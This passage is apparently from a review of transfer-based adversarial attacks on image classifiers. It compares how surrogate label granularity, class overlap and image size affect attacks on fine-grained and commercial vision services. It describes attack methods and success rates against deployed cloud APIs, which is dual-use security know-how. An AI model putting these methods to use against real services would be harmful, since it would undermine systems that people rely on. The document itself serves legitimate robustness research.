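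The generators may also have been trained differently. A surrogate that only separates gorillas from everything else is no use for attacking koalas, so the binary tests presumably needed a separate generator for each of the six classes. A 14-class surrogate can guide one generator for all six. That generator would have had about six times as many images to learn from, and patterns that work on both trucks and koalas may be more likely to transfer. The paper doesn't describe this part of the training clearly enough to rule out this difference.

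The researchers could have run a cleaner test with the data they already had by training every surrogate on the same 25,000 images. They could have merged 24 of the classes into "not a tank" for a binary surrogate and merged fewer for an intermediate one. Only one image in 25 would show a tank, so they would have needed to give the rarer label more weight in training. But different training images could not then have explained any remaining difference in transfer.

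### What shared data and labels add

Adversarial examples from surrogates trained on the victims' own data and labels lowered the victims' accuracy by 57.80 to 71.93 points. Jalwana and colleagues compare these results with the others to argue that the usual tests exaggerate the threat from transfer attacks. Sharing data clearly strengthened the attacks, since all three ensembles lowered accuracy more with it.

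The effect is smaller than argued. The same ensembles with 25 classes and newly collected images fall short by 3.9, 10.4 and 13.8 points. They achieve 81 to 93% of the drop with one fortieth of the classes and a tiny fraction of ImageNet's training images. An attacker who can gather 25,000 suitable photographs can therefore get most of the benefit of the shared data, at least against victims trained on public web images. A victim trained on private or specialized pictures might be much harder to imitate.

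The shared-data results also roughly indicate how quickly any benefit from extra classes diminishes. With three surrogates, going from 2 classes to 25 adds 20.3 points to the victims' accuracy drop, but going from 25 to 1,000 adds only 3.9, even though the 1,000-class surrogates also share all the victims' labels and have far more training data. The same victims lost 71.93 points to a stronger ensemble, so a ceiling on the accuracy drop doesn't explain the small gain.

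### The reverse test, with large surrogates and small victims

The researchers also tested transfer in the opposite direction, training generators on ImageNet images against ImageNet surrogates and testing the perturbations on the models with 2, 14 and 25 classes. The table shows the accuracy drops printed in the paper, followed by two sets of averages.

| Surrogates with 1,000 classes | Binary victims | 14-class victims | 25-class victims |
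|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 30.11 | – | – |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121 | 29.25 | – | – |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.79 | 43.87 | 27.31 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 42.75 | 59.25 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 32.14 | 58.34 |
| Average given in the paper | 31.05 | 37.97 | 49.91 |
| Average of the printed entries | 31.05 | 39.59 | 48.30 |

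The averages for the 14-class and 25-class victims don't match, but they do, to within rounding, if the entries 27.31 and 32.14 are exchanged. These two numbers are almost certainly swapped in one of the paper's calculations or tables. The averages rise with the number of classes in either version.

A larger problem is that the averages cover different attacks. The binary average combines results from one, two and three surrogates, while the other two averages combine results from three, four and four. Adding surrogates usually made attacks stronger in the main experiment, so the attacks on the binary victims may simply have been weaker.

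Only the three-surrogate ensemble was used to attack all three kinds of victim. It lowered accuracy by 33.79 points for binary victims, 43.87 for 14-class victims and 27.31 for 25-class victims (or 32.14 if the entries are swapped). Either way, the 25-class victims lost the least accuracy. With four surrogates, however, they lost more than the 14-class victims, by 16.5 points for the VGG ensemble and at least 26 for the ResNet ensemble. These results are too inconsistent to support a simple rule about the number of classes.

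The researchers interpret the averages in two ways. Transfer may improve as the surrogate's and victim's class counts get closer, or victims with fewer classes may be more robust. The reverse test can't separate these explanations because every surrogate had 1,000 classes, so victims with more classes were also closer to the surrogate's count. Attacking binary, 14-class and 25-class victims with 14-class surrogates would help separate them. The 14-class victims should be easiest to fool if closeness matters most, and the 25-class victims should be easiest if the victim's own class count matters most.

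### Are binary victims really more robust?

A binary model can score 50% on a balanced test by guessing, so the next table applies the earlier correction for guessing to the paper's averages. For each number of classes, it uses the models' mean validation accuracy.

| Victims | Clean accuracy | Average drop | Share of the distance to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 92.3% | 31.05 points | 73% |
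| 14 classes | 84.7% | 37.97 points | 49% |
| 25 classes | 81.6% | 49.91 points | 64% |

By this measure, the attacks damaged the binary victims most, even though the ensembles used against them were smaller on average. The calculation assumes that half of the binary test images came from "everything else", which the paper doesn't confirm. If the researchers tested the tank model only on tanks, a perturbation could lower its accuracy to zero, and the 50% limit would not apply. The raw accuracy drops would then be easier to compare, but the ensembles would still differ.

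Medical image classifiers show the 50% limit clearly. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) used ordinary photographs to make perturbations against models that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The perturbations made the models classify nearly every X-ray as normal. Because half the patients in the test set were healthy, the share of changed diagnoses levelled off at about 50% on all three network designs. The models had become useless for diagnosis, though the 50% figure alone might make them look fairly robust.

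Better-matched perturbations can exceed the limit. In an earlier study, *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) made perturbations from the X-ray models' own training images. These changed 68 to 82% of the diagnoses on five network designs, compared with 2 to 7% for random patterns of the same size. The rate stayed near 50% for two VGG models, again because they assigned almost every image to the same class. On retina scans with four balanced classes, where assigning every image to one class would be wrong 75% of the time, nearly all the rates were between 69 and 75%.

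Both medical studies attacked the victim models directly, so they don't measure transfer from a separate surrogate. But they show that a model with only two classes isn't inherently safe, and that the highest rate an attack reaches can depend more on the number of possible answers than on the model's robustness.

Other experiments give some support to the claim about binary models. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) trained classifiers on three image datasets and found that robustness fell as they added categories. But their training sets grew at the same time, and they showed separately that the amount of data affects robustness even when the categories stay the same.

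Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) removed that confound for handwritten digits in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They trained nine classifiers on two to ten digits, using 10,000 images per classifier, and attacked each one directly. Robustness still fell as the number of digits rose. Classifiers are highly accurate on handwritten digits whether there are two or ten, so all nine started from similar accuracies. But keeping the total number of images constant reduced the images per digit from 5,000 to 1,000. The researchers also compared raw accuracies, which again favors the classifiers with fewer digits.

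These experiments make it plausible that a model with fewer classes is harder to attack directly, as in the toy square, where a point had fewer boundaries near it. But they too add classes instead of merging them, so a two-digit classifier is given no images of the other eight digits. A fairer comparison would give both models the same images and test them on the same yes-or-no question, as *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) did with binary and ten-class training.

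## From general object classes to bird species, car models and cloud services

Jalwana and colleagues gave their surrogates between 2 and 25 classes, but their main attack always targeted general ImageNet models. Many real victim models are specialized. An attacker who has only a model of everyday objects may face a classifier that separates 200 bird species, or a commercial service that describes photographs with labels from a list the attacker has never seen. Three papers from 2021 and 2022 tested this situation.

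### A ten-class surrogate against 200 bird species

*Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (Qin, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows neither the victim's labels nor the size of its images. In the bird test, the surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The victims were three networks trained to identify the species in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. One CIFAR-10 class is "bird", which covers all 200 victim labels, so the adversarial examples should transfer here if nesting the victim's labels inside a surrogate label guaranteed transfer.

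An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can't raise the usual loss. Qin and colleagues raised the surrogate's entropy instead:

$$H(x) = -\sum_i p_i(x) \log p_i(x)$$

The attack maximizes the entropy of the surrogate's output, which pushes the probabilities of the ten classes toward being equal. A final step changes every pixel by the full budget, here 15/255, in the direction the attack had already moved it.

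The paper introduces two attacks. ICE trains a special surrogate so that raising its entropy produces images that fool the ordinary surrogate. The Sine Attack (SA) adds the same three waves, described by just nine numbers, to every image, one for each color channel. The table compares both with seven earlier attacks. FGSM, for example, takes a single gradient step, and UAP adds one pattern to every image. The results include only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. The last column gives the average for the same surrogate and the same three network designs when the victims were trained on CIFAR-100.

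| Attack | Birds, VGG-16 | Birds, ResNet-18 | Birds, DenseNet-26 | Birds, average | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.4% | 22.7% | 32.6% | 23.2% | 65.5% |
| MI | 13.6% | 22.0% | 30.7% | 22.1% | 63.6% |
| DI | 31.8% | 49.2% | 72.5% | 51.2% | 55.6% |
| TI-DIM | 40.9% | 62.8% | 73.4% | 59.0% | 49.6% |
| MTA | 42.6% | 51.3% | 62.3% | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| UAP | 18.2% | 31.0% | 47.5% | 32.2% | 73.5% |
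| RAP | 45.9% | 60.5% | 72.6% | 59.7% | 73.6% |
| ICE | 47.9% | 66.8% | 87.3% | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| SA | 50.3% | 92.5% | 95.2% | 79.3% | 80.5% |

Adversarial examples can clearly transfer from a surrogate with ten general classes to victim models that classify 200 bird species. Whether bird species are harder to attack than CIFAR-100's general classes depends on the method. FGSM did much worse on birds, TI-DIM did better, and SA did about equally well on both. The victim models' input images also differ in width, at 112 pixels for birds and 32 for CIFAR-100.

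The bird victim models were poor classifiers even on clean images, with accuracies of 49.2%, 54.9% and 48.3%, compared with 65 to 69% for the CIFAR-100 models. A model that is right only about half the time probably gets many of its correct answers by a narrow margin, so almost any disturbance could make those answers wrong.

Much of the success seems to come from disturbing the image in general. On CIFAR-100, the final step raised the plain iterative attack's average success rate from 13% to 48%, although it only enlarges the perturbation and adds no information about the surrogate. The researchers did not test random patterns of the same size, so we don't know how much of the remaining success needs a surrogate. SA's results also count against the idea that coarse surrogates help by revealing what all birds have in common, because its three waves are the same for every picture and contain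 nothing that resembles a bird.

### Adding hundreds of classes to the surrogates

Qin and colleagues also attacked public ImageNet models, using three ResNet-18 surrogates together. One was trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the other two were trained on disjoint sets of 351 and 257 ImageNet classes. The attacked images came from the remaining 392 ImageNet classes.

| Attack | Average | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-161 | Inception-v1 | Inception-v3 |
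|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.7% | 8.9% | 6.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| MI | 8.6% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| DI | 6.8% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| TI-DIM | 19.9% | 21.9% | 18.7% | 22.0% | 16.9% |
| MTA | 18.9% | 19.6% | 16.3% | 22.5% | 17.2% |
| UAP | 18.0% | 21.2% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 17.8% |
| RAP | 21.2% | 23.9% | 19.5% | 23.0% | 18.3% |
| ICE | 33.7% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 35.0% | 38.3% |
| SA | 35.1% | 30.6% | 23.8% | 43.3% | 42.5% |

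The attacks succeeded far less often than they did on birds, even though the surrogates now covered 618 classes instead of ten. These victim models were larger and better trained, and they take bigger images, so we can't tell from the two tables what the extra classes contributed.

A separate test on CIFAR-100 is more useful because it keeps the same victims while adding surrogates. The next table gives averages over four victims. PGD is the plain iterative attack.

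| Classes known to the surrogates | PGD | FGSM | UAP | ICE | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 61.0% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 and 257 | 51.3% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| 10 and 351 | 49.5% | 44.4% | 70.1% | 73.5% | 78.2% |
| 10, 257 and 351 | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |

Adding surrogate classes did not reliably improve transfer. Only ICE improved much, and it also had hundreds of thousands more training images and one or two more surrogates. PGD and SA hardly changed. FGSM lost about 17 points when the attacker added either of the larger class sets to CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues suspect that image size is the cause, since the added surrogates take images 56 or 84 pixels wide and the attacker has to resize the perturbations to fit CIFAR-100.

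The number of outputs did matter in one experiment on ICE. The outputs of its special surrogate don't represent particular classes, so their number can change without any change to the training images or labels. Success rose as the number of outputs increased from 30 to 300, then levelled off. A wider output layer may simply give ICE more freedom to shape its perturbations. The experiment doesn't involve finer labels, but it suggests that output width can affect transfer on its own.

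How well a victim had learned its task predicts SA's success in Qin and colleagues' experiments better than how many labels it had. When they attacked each dataset with surrogates trained on the other three, SA's average success was 54% against victims with 10 labels, 80% with 100, 83% with 257 and 86% with 351. But the victims' average clean accuracy also fell, from 89% to 61% and then to 43% for the last two groups. The public ImageNet models partly separate the two effects, since they have 1,000 labels but are much more accurate than the 257- and 351-label victims. SA succeeded on only about 35% of images against them, although image size and network design changed too.

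### ImageNet surrogates against coarse and fine tasks

The bird classifiers in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) were much better, with clean accuracy of about 87%. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained generators on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. Each generator alters a picture within a budget of 10/255. It is trained to make the features in a middle layer of the surrogate as different as possible from those of the clean picture, rather than to produce a wrong label. The surrogate's labels therefore influence the attack only through the features it learned from them.

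The victim models performed seven tasks, which the researchers divide into coarse-grained and fine-grained. The coarse-grained tasks are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). The fine-grained tasks are bird species, car models and aircraft variants, with three victim models for each. The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points for two of the four surrogates under the basic version of the attack.

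| Task | Classes | Image width | Clean accuracy | Drop, VGG-16 surrogate | Drop, DenseNet-169 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 | 93.8% | 36.4 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 | 74.3% | 51.8 | 35.3 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 96 | 77.6% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| SVHN | 10 | 32 | 96.0% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Birds | 200 | 448 | 86.9% | 39.0 | 56.8 |
| Cars | 196 | 448 | 93.6% | 33.7 | 59.2 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 448 | 92.1% | 46.7 | 68.8 |

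Averaged over all four surrogates, the fine victims lost 44.3 points and the coarse victims 22.6. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since repeated runs with the VGG-16 surrogate typically varied by no more than two points. Fine labels may make a victim easier to fool, perhaps because it has more boundaries near each image, but the gap alone doesn't establish this.

Results on the individual tasks don't fit such a simple rule. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both have ten everyday classes, yet the VGG-16 generator lowered one victim's accuracy by 36 points and the other's by 8. CIFAR-100 and the aircraft task have 100 classes each. With the VGG-16 surrogate, the CIFAR-100 victim lost 71% of its accuracy above chance and the aircraft victim lost 51%. With DenseNet-169 the order reversed, to 48% and 76%. The gap between coarse and fine tasks also depends on the attack. The plain iterative attack lowered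 accuracy by an average of 9.7 points on the coarse tasks and 7.7 on the fine ones.

Image size is one likely reason for the gap. The generators were trained on images 224 pixels wide, but three of the coarse tasks use images 32 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues suggest that images this small produce cruder features, which have less in common with ImageNet features. They also point to normalization, the rescaling of pixel values before an image enters the network. Only the fine victims use the same settings as ImageNet models. A version of the attack trained with random normalization lowered coarse accuracy by a further 2.7 points and fine accuracy by a further 7.2. If mismatched normalization were the coarse victims' main protection, we would expect this change to have lowered their accuracy more than that of the fine victims.

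The victims' designs differ as well. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which later attacked the same victims with surrogates trained without labels, describes the CIFAR victims as similar to VGG networks. That would explain why VGG surrogates did so well against them. Among the fine-grained victims, DenseNet-169's generator cut accuracy on cars to 9.6% for a ResNet-50 but only to 44.5% and 49.1% for the other two networks. All three had the same labels and pictures, so the gap of about 35 to 40 points came from the networks. Classifiers for such tasks also usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. If these did, they started with features learned from the same pictures used to train the surrogates.

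Clean accuracy matters less here than in Qin and colleagues' work on birds. The fine victims averaged 90.9% and the coarse ones 85.4%, so the fine victims' accuracy could fall slightly further, but this difference is far too small to explain a gap of 22 points.

It is better to compare only ResNet-50 victims, because Zhang and colleagues attacked one trained on ImageNet and one trained on each fine-grained task. The percentages below give the drop in accuracy as a share of the gap between the victim's accuracy without an attack and that of random guessing.

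| ResNet-50 victim | VGG-16 surrogate | DenseNet-169 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same labels as the surrogate | 66% | 91% |
| Birds | 63% | 75% |
| Cars | 58% | 90% |
| Aircraft | 69% | 92% |

With the design held constant, specialized labels made a victim neither much more nor much less vulnerable. Image size and training still differ between ImageNet and the fine-grained tasks, but this result is more reliable than the gap between the two groups.

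### ImageNet is not a coarse surrogate

Calling this a test of coarse surrogates would also be misleading, because the ImageNet models had 1,000 labels and no victim had more than 200. ImageNet is especially detailed on animals, and many of its canine and bird classes are single breeds or species, such as the great grey owl, which *AIM* (2025), a later paper on generators, uses as a target. Its labels for cars and aircraft are broader, such as "sports car" and "airliner".

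The difference in granularity is therefore smaller for birds than for cars or aircraft. Yet with both surrogates in the table of tasks, the bird victims' losses, measured by the distance to guessing, fall between those of the car and aircraft victims. If the difference in granularity strongly affected transfer in either direction, the bird victims should stand apart from the others. The victims did not include a dog-breed classifier, which would have been a good test of a surrogate with labels about as fine as the victim's.

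Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction by training a generator on 5,794 bird pictures against a classifier of bird species. The generator lowered the average accuracy of seven ImageNet models from 74.2% to 44.2%. Against two networks per task, it lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 68.3% on cars and from 92.0% to 57.9% on aircraft. It was less effective there than the generator trained with ResNet-152 on ImageNet, which lowered accuracy on the same networks to 60.7% and 41.8%. Zhang and colleagues take the weaker results as a reason to use a large dataset. That is plausible, since the ImageNet generator was trained on about 200 times as many pictures, but the surrogate's labels and network also differed.

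### Commercial services with their own vocabularies

A successful attack is harder to define on commercial image services. A service may return several labels for one picture, each with a confidence score, and possibly none of them exactly matches the surrogate's label. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, which tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They trained their surrogates on ten ImageNet classes, with roughly 500 pictures per class. They combined nine attacks with different surrogates and training methods to make 180 settings, applied each setting to 200 pictures and sent the resulting 36,000 images to the services.

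To judge the answers, they first sent clean pictures of each class to every service and picked out the relevant labels by hand. For the surrogate class "weapon", for example, "gun" and "knife" were both acceptable. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% on Google and AWS, or below 10% on Baidu and Aliyun, which tend to give lower scores. An attack succeeded if no acceptable label remained, and the misclassification rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. They also measured a matching rate, the share of images for which the service returned a label equivalent to the surrogate's wrong label. An image can count toward both rates or only one, because a service can return the right label and the wrong one together.

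This method makes a victim with many fine labels behave like one with coarse labels. The list for "baseball" included "sports", so a baseball picture that lost the label "baseball" but kept "sports" counted as a failed attack. Such lists would hide many of the within-group errors that Ozbulak and colleagues found so common. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that lists that are too broad lower the misclassification rate. Other choices could raise it, because a correct label that falls just below the confidence threshold counts as lost, and the rate includes images whose clean versions the service had already failed to label correctly.

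The table gives average rates over all settings that used ResNet surrogates. The last column comes from a separate test with random patterns.

| Service | Misclassification rate | Matching rate | Misclassification rate, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

To make a random pattern, the researchers moved every pixel up or down by 0.1, or about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or 1,000 had failed. They used the surrogate to select the pattern but did not use its gradients. These patterns beat the average gradient attack on all four services, though the comparison isn't even, because some of the gradient attacks are designed to keep their changes small, which lowers that average. Nevertheless, a service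 can evidently lose the right label just because a picture is noisy, so the raw rates are weak evidence of what the surrogates had learned. The matching rates are harder to explain by noise alone, since the service has to make the same mistake as the surrogate, but they are low.

One comparison in the paper bears more directly on the surrogate's labels. Some surrogates learned only from about 4,000 pictures of the ten classes. Others were pretrained on all of ImageNet, and the researchers then retrained only the last layer on the ten classes. These kept features learned from 1,000 classes and were about five points more accurate. Yet pretraining lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. Features learned from a hundred times as many classes, and far more pictures, gave an untargeted attacker no advantage. But a real advantage could have been hard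 to detect, because so much of the success was apparently due to noise.

Mao and colleagues also attacked the services' gender classifiers, using surrogates with the same two labels as the victims. The three services that offered gender classification classified women as men in 2.8 to 8.2% of cases and men as women in 3.6 to 11.7%. The attacks were not especially successful, even though the labels matched exactly. However, faces are a different kind of image, and with two labels there is only one possible wrong label for each image.

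### Later attacks on birds, cars and aircraft

Work from 2025 produced stronger attacks on these fine-grained tasks but did not settle whether fine labels make a victim model more vulnerable. *NAT* (2025) trains generators to disrupt individual neurons in the surrogate. With one attempt per image, it lowered average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft from 90.8% to 40.9%, compared with 50.9% for the generator from *Beyond ImageNet Attack* in the same test. *NAT* lowered accuracy to 18.0% with ten attempts and to 12.4% with forty.

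The choice of network still matters as much as it did in 2022. After ten attempts by *NAT*, accuracy on cars was 5.1% for the ResNet-50 and 40.1% for the SE-ResNet-101, although both used the same labels. On aircraft, accuracy was 3.5% and 26.4%, respectively. Differences this large within one task would easily hide a moderate effect of label granularity between tasks.

Targeted attacks have also begun to work across these datasets. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used an ImageNet surrogate to push an SVHN classifier toward chosen digits and succeeded 19.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% and 9.9% for two earlier methods. Random guessing among the ten digits would match the target 10% of the time, so only the newest method clearly did better than chance.

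The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues covers several attacks that use generators, but its benchmark uses ImageNet classes, so it adds no evidence about specialized victim models. The bird, car and aircraft tests all vary the pictures as well as the labels. A direct test would train two copies of the same network on the same bird photographs, one with species labels and the other with family labels, and attack both with the same adversarial images.

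## Surrogates that share few or no classes with the victim

The tests on birds, cars and aircraft also changed which classes the surrogate and victim shared, and the effect of that change can look like an effect of granularity. Suppose an attack makes a victim mistake a beagle for a poodle. The attack would count as a failure if the victim's owner merged both breeds into "dog". But the same error would also disappear if the victim had never learned the poodle class, even if its other labels stayed just as narrow. Ozbulak and colleagues found that 85% of successful attacks on canines made the model predict another canine, so losing a few neighboring classes could matter a great deal.

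Two studies from 2021 kept the number and the fineness of the classes constant and changed only which ones the models shared.

### Aiming at a class the surrogate never learned

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?*, grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 superclasses of five classes each. The "hound" superclass contains beagles, basset hounds and three other breeds. The surrogates were trained on 15 superclasses and the victims on the other 15, so they shared no labels or training images, but their labels were equally broad.

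They divided the superclasses between the surrogates and the victims in two ways. Test 1 separated related superclasses, so the surrogates learned hounds, spaniels, house cats and small vehicles, while the victims learned terriers, retrievers, big cats and large vehicles. In Test 2, the surrogates learned all four kinds of dog, and the victims learned both kinds of cat and both kinds of road vehicle.

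A targeted attack normally raises the surrogate's probability for the wanted label, but here the surrogate has no such label. The attacker therefore needs a proxy class, a class the surrogate does know and that the victim tends to confuse with the target. To find one, the researchers showed the victims clean images from each of the surrogate's classes and recorded the answers in a class correspondence matrix:

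$$M_{ij} = \text{share of clean images from surrogate class } i \text{ that the victim labels } j$$

A victim without a "lizard" label often classifies lizards as "snake". An attacker who wants the victim to output "snake" therefore perturbs an image until the surrogate classifies it as "lizard". The matrix was similar across victim networks, and most of the strong links were intuitive, so an attacker could probably guess many of them without querying the victim.

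The researchers compared two ways of moving an image toward the proxy class. The output-layer attack raises the surrogate's final probability for that class. The feature-layer attack uses small extra classifiers that recognize the proxy class from the features of several layers inside the surrogate. It changes the image so that its features resemble those of the proxy class and differ from those of the original image. Both attacks used the same two surrogates, ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255.

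The table gives averages over six victims. Any wrong answer counts toward the error rate, but only the target label counts toward targeted success. The rows for all pairs are averages over the researchers' full lists, which include pairs not shown here.

| Test | Target | Proxy | Output layer, error rate | Output layer, targeted success | Feature layer, error rate | Feature layer, targeted success |
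|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 27.6% | 13.8% | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 26.3% | 6.2% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Boat | 25.2% | 1.1% | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| 1 | Snake | Lizard | 31.6% | 12.3% | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| 1 | Big cat | House cat | 29.8% | 11.3% | 74.1% | 54.1% |
| 1 | Beetle | Insect | 29.6% | 8.1% | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| 1 | Beetle | Spider | 24.5% | 2.5% | 45.9% | 5.7% |
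| 1 | All 11 pairs | | 27.1% | 7.3% | 63.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Train | 29.5% | 8.1% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Boat | 27.5% | 3.0% | 48.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | Spider | Insect | 28.2% | 7.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| 2 | House cat | Spaniel | 26.0% | 5.1% | 59.7% | 22.5% |
| 2 | All 10 pairs | | 27.1% | 5.2% | 54.5% | 21.1% |

The two Test 1 rows for large vehicles have the same surrogates, victims, starting images and target, and differ only in the proxy. The feature-layer attack hit the target 2.1% of the time with "boat" as the proxy and 65.3% of the time with "small vehicle", which also raised the error rate by 16 points. The gap between 2-class and 25-class surrogates in the main experiment by Jalwana and colleagues was 20 points. If a study replaces one set of surrogate classes with another, a single well-placed class could therefore change the result about as much as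 the number of classes appears to.

All eleven pairs in Test 1 had a strong link in the matrix, but targeted success stayed below 10% for three of them. The victim may confuse boats with large vehicles because of a feature that the perturbation doesn't reproduce, such as overall shape.

The feature-layer attack was less successful in Test 2, where the surrogate and victim had less in common. Its average error rate fell by 9 points and its targeted success by 11. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the fall to the smaller conceptual overlap, which is plausible, although the victims in the two tests also had different classes to tell apart. The output-layer attack's error rate was 27.1% in both tests. Since this rate was the same despite the difference in overlap, it may mostly reflect general damage to the images, but the researchers didn't run a test with random noise that could confirm this.

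They call the best results notable because targeted attacks between ImageNet models with identical labels had reached about 50% at most. That comparison favors the new attack, because a victim that errs at random hits a given target one time in 14 if it has 15 labels, but one time in 999 if it has 1,000. The comparison also lacks a control in which the surrogate and the victim are trained on the same 15 superclasses, which would show how much success the attacker loses when the classes differ.

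Still, the surrogates gave the attacker information about the victims. Another attack estimated the victim's gradient from repeated queries. On its own, it made victims classify 4% of images as "large vehicle" after 500 queries. When it started from the feature-layer perturbation, the figure was 80%, compared with 65% for the perturbation alone.

### Why the middle layers work better

Whether the attack targeted the output layer or the middle layers mattered more than the difference between Test 1 and Test 2. According to the researchers, an output-layer attack is fitted to the surrogate's exact decision boundaries, which a victim with different classes doesn't have. The features inside the two networks may be much more alike than their outputs.

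Later experiments with untargeted attacks support this. In *NAT*'s tests on birds, cars and aircraft, the generator by Poursaeed and colleagues, which attacks the surrogate's output, reduced the victims' average accuracy to 69.8%. The generator from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, which disrupts a middle layer, reduced it to 50.9%. An attack that only disrupts a middle layer doesn't use the output labels, so it can also work on surrogates trained without labels.

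In the earlier experiments, Jalwana and colleagues attacked the surrogate's output, so their results reflect both what the surrogates learned from their labels and how well those labels served as a target for the attack. A surrogate trained on coarse labels could have useful features and still produce adversarial examples that transfer badly, because its output layer points the attack in an unhelpful direction.

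### The starting image

The figures above are averages over starting images from every victim class except the target, and success varied widely among those classes. When the attacker aimed at "snake" by way of "lizard", the feature-layer attack succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. For "beetle" by way of "insect", success ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi. Monkeys were not the easiest starting point for every target, so the ranking of classes by difficulty depends on the target.

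In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found that transfer differed by up to 12.5% between random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, even with the same models and attacks. About half of their 19,025 candidate images were fragile enough that ordinary noise or a change of contrast made at least one of seven models misclassify them.

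Experiments that change the victims' classes usually change the attacked images too, so some of the difference between victims with coarse and fine labels may come from the images.

### Finer labels on both sides

Inkawhich and colleagues also used ordinary ImageNet models with 1,000 classes as surrogates to attack models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labeled with 365 kinds of scene. They expected individual classes to be harder to target because both label sets are much finer than the 15 superclasses. About ten classes appear in both collections, so the researchers could compare shared classes, such as "carousel", with proxies, such as "mountain tent" for "campsite". They chose 20 promising pairs from the correspondence matrix. The table gives separate averages for shared classes and proxies.

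| Pairs | Output layer, error rate | Output layer, targeted success | Feature layer, error rate | Feature layer, targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with a shared class | 58.2% | 3.1% | 88.8% | 43.7% |
| 12 with a proxy only | 57.6% | 2.3% | 83.7% | 26.4% |

Sharing the class raised the feature-layer attack's targeted success by 17 points but its error rate by only 5. A shared class therefore helps an attacker much more when they want a particular wrong answer than when any wrong answer will do. The 17-point gain is an average, and success varied widely between classes. Among the shared classes, it ranged from 21% for "barn" to 81% for "shoe shop", while "campsite", which had only a proxy, reached 60%.

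Finer labels didn't make targeting harder overall. The proxies did about as well as those in the superclass tests, although a random error would now hit the target far less often. Error rates were much higher than in those tests, with the output-layer attack's rate rising from 27% to 58%. Finer labels may have caused this increase by putting more boundaries near each image, but the victims also recognized scenes instead of objects, and the attacker used three surrogate networks instead of two, so these changes could also explain it.

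More recent attacks can do without the proxy class. *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024) describes a generator that learns from 200 ImageNet classes and can then target the other 800. However, its surrogate had already been trained on all 1,000 classes, so the targets were new only to the generator. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025; also circulated as *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks*) sets a stricter test, with victims trained on other datasets. Its generator takes an image of the target instead of a class label and imitates the image's middle-layer features.

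With ImageNet surrogates, the new method made classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft output the attacker's chosen class for 5 to 21% of images, compared with 0.5 to 1% for random guessing. Two earlier methods stayed below 2%. On STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, the new method reached only 6 to 7%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Fine-grained classes evidently don't prevent a targeted attack by themselves. But these are the same datasets as in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, and the fine-grained images are much larger, so the comparison between coarse and fine victims is again confounded by image size.

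### Varying the overlap step by step

Inkawhich and colleagues compared two fixed ways of dividing the classes, while Luke Richards and colleagues varied the overlap gradually in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021). Each of Richards and colleagues' models learned half of a dataset's classes, which was 5 for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of small clothing pictures) and 50 for CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). They never merged classes, so granularity stayed the same.

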